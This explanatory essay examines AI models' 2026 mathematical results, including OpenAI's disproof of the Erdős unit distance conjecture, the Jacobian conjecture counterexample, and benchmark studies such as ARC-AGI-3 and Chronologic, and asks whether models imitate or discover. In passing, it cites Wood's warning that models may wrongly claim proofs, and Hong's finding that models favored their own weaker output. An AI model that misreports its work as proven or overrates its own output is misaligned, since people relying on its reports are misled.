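The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. Writing a Gaussian integer takes two whole numbers, so the Gaussian integers have degree 2. In a suitable system of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᶠ combinations, and using powers of the factors gives more. The shorter proof by Alon and colleagues needs only one prime, such as 101.

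Larger systems also have drawbacks. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to any number in the system, and the numbers may be more thinly spread. But mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to build an endless tower of larger and larger systems in which these drawbacks stay limited.

A number in such a system is a point in a space of 2f dimensions. The construction takes all the points inside a fixed window in that space and flattens them onto a plane, like a shadow. It uses special systems in which a step of length 1 in this shadow also has length 1 in every other shadow of the same kind, so a step from the inner part of the window never leaves it. For some constants A and B, with A larger than B,

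2 × number of pairs ≥ Aᶠ

number of points ≤ Bᶠ

and therefore

2 × number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log A / log B)

The exponent is above 1 and doesn't change as f grows, which is enough to refute the conjecture. If A were 11 and B were 10, the exponent would be 1.04. In the shorter proof, it is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

### What the literature already contained

Nearly every tool in the proof came from earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used primes that split to produce numbers with special properties, but they needed only one such number at a time, and the new proof needs a great many. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown that the endless towers exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many chosen primes split, which is more than the new proof requires. Others had used towers to pack spheres and to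 design error-correcting codes.

Using a high-dimensional system is a natural idea for sphere packing and coding, which are high-dimensional problems, but the unit distance problem is set in the plane. Alon and colleagues describe the growing degree as a novel ingredient, and they say the key novelty of their version is the two lemmas that connect the number systems to pairs of points.

The model's own argument was correct but more complicated than necessary. It used several primes and had to balance their number against the drawbacks of the tower, and Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the model's paper didn't properly credit closely related earlier work. We would normally assume that a person who left out such references had found the ideas independently. But a model has in some sense read everything, so we can't tell from the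 missing references whether it recalled the ideas or worked them out again.

### How the model found it

OpenAI published only an abridged and rewritten version of the chain of thought. No outside expert has seen the original, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted by Smithsonian magazine, complained that the company disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or use of computation. The published text is reasonable evidence of which ideas came up but weaker evidence of how the model chose between them.

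In one passage, the model wrote that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples rather than just an annoyance. It continued, "Number fields deserve a closer look," referring to the number systems described above. The number theorist Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, found that a large majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

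This way of controlling computation seems the hardest to explain as imitation. A model that divided its time as experts do would have spent most of it trying to prove the conjecture. But the prompt may have encouraged the model to look for a counterexample, and we can't rule this out without seeing the prompt.

Models seem to pick up people's pessimism about famous problems. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who has solved several Erdős problems with AI, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems it recognized as unsolved. He and a friend learned to word their prompts so that the problems seemed easier. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up on the cycle double cover conjecture, which the model proved. The models may have copied the habit of stopping early on famous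 problems from human text. If so, the habit held them back, and changing the prompt was enough to overcome it.

After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time computation. Even with the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, observes that longer reasoning raised OpenAI's success rate more than repeated independent attempts would have. If doubling the tokens were only as good as doubling the number of attempts, a success rate of 10% would rise to 19% after one doubling and 34% after two.

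This is close to the thinking-time test, on a problem whose answer no text contained. Long chains beat many short ones, which favors the added-computation account. But the result covers only one problem, which OpenAI chose because the model had already solved it, and it can't show whether a base model would ever have found the proof.

Luck is a poor explanation for a success rate of one half. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt, and thinks this is mostly because it can solve a few of them, not because it has a 0.4% chance on each.

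Rybin also estimates that the successful run cost less than $100. The published summary is 120 pages long, so if the original was 20 times longer, it had 2,400 pages, or at most two million tokens. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the cost estimate leaves out failed runs and all the other problems that OpenAI tried. Results from a Google DeepMind team give a better idea of the full cost of a discovery. The team's agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem attempted. At $300 each, that is about $12,000 for every problem solved.

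### Originality and patience

Shankar concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and can carry them out. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. In *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, the mathematician Keith Devlin argues that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already written about. On this view, the model added the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and the effort to pursue it.

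Understanding AI also says the result was not a radical break from earlier progress. The problem suited a system that knows more mathematics than any person and will work through approaches that probably won't succeed. Most people had expected that proving the conjecture would take major new ideas, but disproving it took only a clever extension of Erdős's own construction.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal two months later, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but that seemed "very scary" because there were many ways to set it up, intuition gave little guidance, and such attempts often fail. He suggests that AI systems can pursue difficult approaches like this for longer without getting overwhelmed.

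Sawin explains why this line of work was so discouraging. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. The leading terms of the calculation are then exactly the same as Erdős's, whichever system one picks, so someone who tried one system after another would see no improvement and no reason to try a sequence of them. The gain appears only when the degree grows while the size of the window stays fixed.

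Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, says that to succeed, a person would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious intention to disprove it, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory. If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would have met all four. Nobody had a reason to bring the experts on the companion paper together to look for a counterexample. Wood thinks that if someone had, they would have found one in no more time than they spent reading and thinking about the model's solution.

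Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, first misunderstood the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. His comments include a way to make this intuition more precise. The difficulty of a proof depends on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like

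2ᵏ + t

because without the hints, the expert could still try all 2ᵏ possibilities. A 10-bit hint is worth about a thousand attempts, and a 30-bit hint about a billion.

For this problem, Gowers suggests three hints: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and try number fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Sawin supplied the third and thought it would help a great deal, though probably not enough to make the rest an exercise. The first hint gives more than one bit of information to someone who doesn't expect it. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

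Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short, and much shorter than for the 2010s proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly settled a related Erdős problem. A patient searcher can do without a short set of hints. GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could also disprove the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint, which fits this account. Gowers didn't expect the limit to last, and bet that models would soon solve problems whose solutions are harder to explain this way.

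Daniel Litt also thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but he guessed that such cases may not be rare. It was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Wood warns that the announcement reports a success and doesn't show how often models wrongly claim a proof.

### Whether combining known tools is imitation

Shankar calls the proof very "human", and one of OpenAI's researchers said that the output resembled how he works. So the claim about outputs holds. The edited chain of thought isn't enough to settle the claim about process. OpenAI's description of a "general-purpose reasoning model" also doesn't specify how much of the model's training rewarded matching human text.

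The tools came from human text, but the model may have learned which ones to try, and how long to keep trying, from a verifier's feedback.

Models have done things that no person had done, so the ceiling claim can hold only if it means that a model can't do what people couldn't have done. Sawin, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, said that humans apparently hadn't come up with the idea but weren't incapable of it. That ceiling is very high, because people could probably have found most of the theorems they can understand if they had known where to look.

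Abreu and colleagues' model only had to connect two facts, whereas the new proof required choosing a few tools from the whole of mathematics, adapting each one, and continuing without any sign of success. A defender of the imitation account could still call the proof pooling, since it combines things that different people knew. But then any theorem that follows from published ones is also pooling, and the account no longer rules anything out. Byrnes's view that models depend on concepts people invented is compatible with the proof, but it doesn't explain why this model found it and mathematicians didn't.

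People have also learned a method from the model's proof. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

These results made outdated a question that several writers had discussed a year earlier. Patel had asked why language models, with all their knowledge, had never made a major discovery. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern suggested that they might be unable to because their parameters stay fixed and they don't think in the background, as people do between tasks. Gwern proposed a program that would keep pairing random ideas, have a model look for connections, and save the interesting ones, and guessed that this could multiply costs by up to 20.

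OpenAI's model made this kind of connection, between geometry and a distant part of number theory, apparently without such a program. So fixed parameters and the lack of background thinking don't prevent a discovery when someone has already asked the question. Gwern's explanation may still apply to discoveries that begin with a question nobody has asked.

### Other proofs of 2026

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of several numbers into another list of the same length, with each new number calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map could then undo it everywhere.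 A formula for one map that has a constant nonzero determinant but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute the conjecture.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that a proof checker confirmed Alpöge's three-dimensional example on the day it was announced. It also reports that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute-force search. Choosing among attempts is easy when each can be checked quickly, but something still had to guide the search to a good candidate.

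OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all from an early version of its Astra model. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $200 per solution. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each proof.

One of the ten settled a problem that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, about games played by two people who share quantum particles. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes how the proof starts from his paper and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably knew between them. The proof again combines existing knowledge, but access to the literature was evidently not enough to find it, since Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier without much progress.

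In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related problems, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to develop an approach by two other mathematicians, and by mid-August had shown that a simpler, frictionless version of the equations can break down. The dispute makes it harder to tell how much of the central idea came from a model.

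Two proofs from October required less human preparation or more invention. On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they had a Lean version of the proof the next day. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

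Moshkovitz's judgment is the hardest to reconcile with the view that models only recombine what people have written. In April, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* had already described a smaller case, in which ChatGPT proved a conjecture by a method no human had thought of. A patient search through known tools explains these two cases less well than it explains the unit distance proof, although even a new construction consists of familiar steps at some level, as the division of a 40-digit number does.

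### Models that have read only old text

All these models were trained on modern mathematics. A model trained only on old text could show how far the same methods go when they start from fewer human ideas. Hassabis's question about relativity is the standard example. So far, tests of such models have shown more about how accurately they reflect their period than about what they can discover.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, drawing nearly all the answers from texts of the time. A question might ask for a missing sentence, a line of dialogue for a character, or what an Indian historian of 1922 would have written about schools. The researchers first measured whether each model gave the period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. This table compares talkie, the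 model trained on text from before 1931, with its twin trained on web text:

| Type of question | Talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing to a given subject or form | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

However, models trained only on old text were better at recognizing good answers than producing them, and they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. If such a model failed to discover relativity, it might be because it writes and reasons poorly, not because its sources limited what it could discover.

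The inference questions don't test discovery, because they come mostly from old textbooks and a right answer repeats or applies what people of the time knew. Sixty-two of them help detect leaks, because they require information that nobody had at the time and a model should decline to answer them. They complement the check for knowledge of later events, which talkie didn't entirely pass.

Underwood and colleagues also checked whether modern models had memorized the old books. They removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. With a success rate of 1%, they would have had about a 91% chance of getting at least one right.

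### Games without instructions and research without a checker

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a different kind of novelty. A model has to act in small game-like environments without instructions, and work out the rules and the goal from the results of its actions. The task is much like the blicket detector task that language models failed in 2023. Models have no written account of the environments to imitate, though people designed them around familiar notions such as objects and goals.

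When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

The March scores fitted the imitation account's prediction that success rates fall sharply where familiar ideas don't apply, but the November scores contradict it. Sutton's complaint that language models can't learn the consequences of actions also looks much weaker, at least within a single task. But the scores alone don't show what changed. Developers may have trained the later models on many similar games, which would make the environments less novel. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores also shows how much results depend on the program around a model, including how it presents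 the game and records earlier moves.

Hong's study of six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, also from November, gives contrary evidence. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analyzing a data center. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82% when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

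The model that produced the unit distance proof and the models in Hong's study all reused existing ideas, as the imitation account predicts, but they differed more in persistence. The first dropped one approach after another until it found one that worked, while the models in Hong's study settled for their first. This is probably because a model can often tell whether a proof works by checking its steps, whereas a research report has no such test. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they might not have chosen the best attempt even if they had made more.
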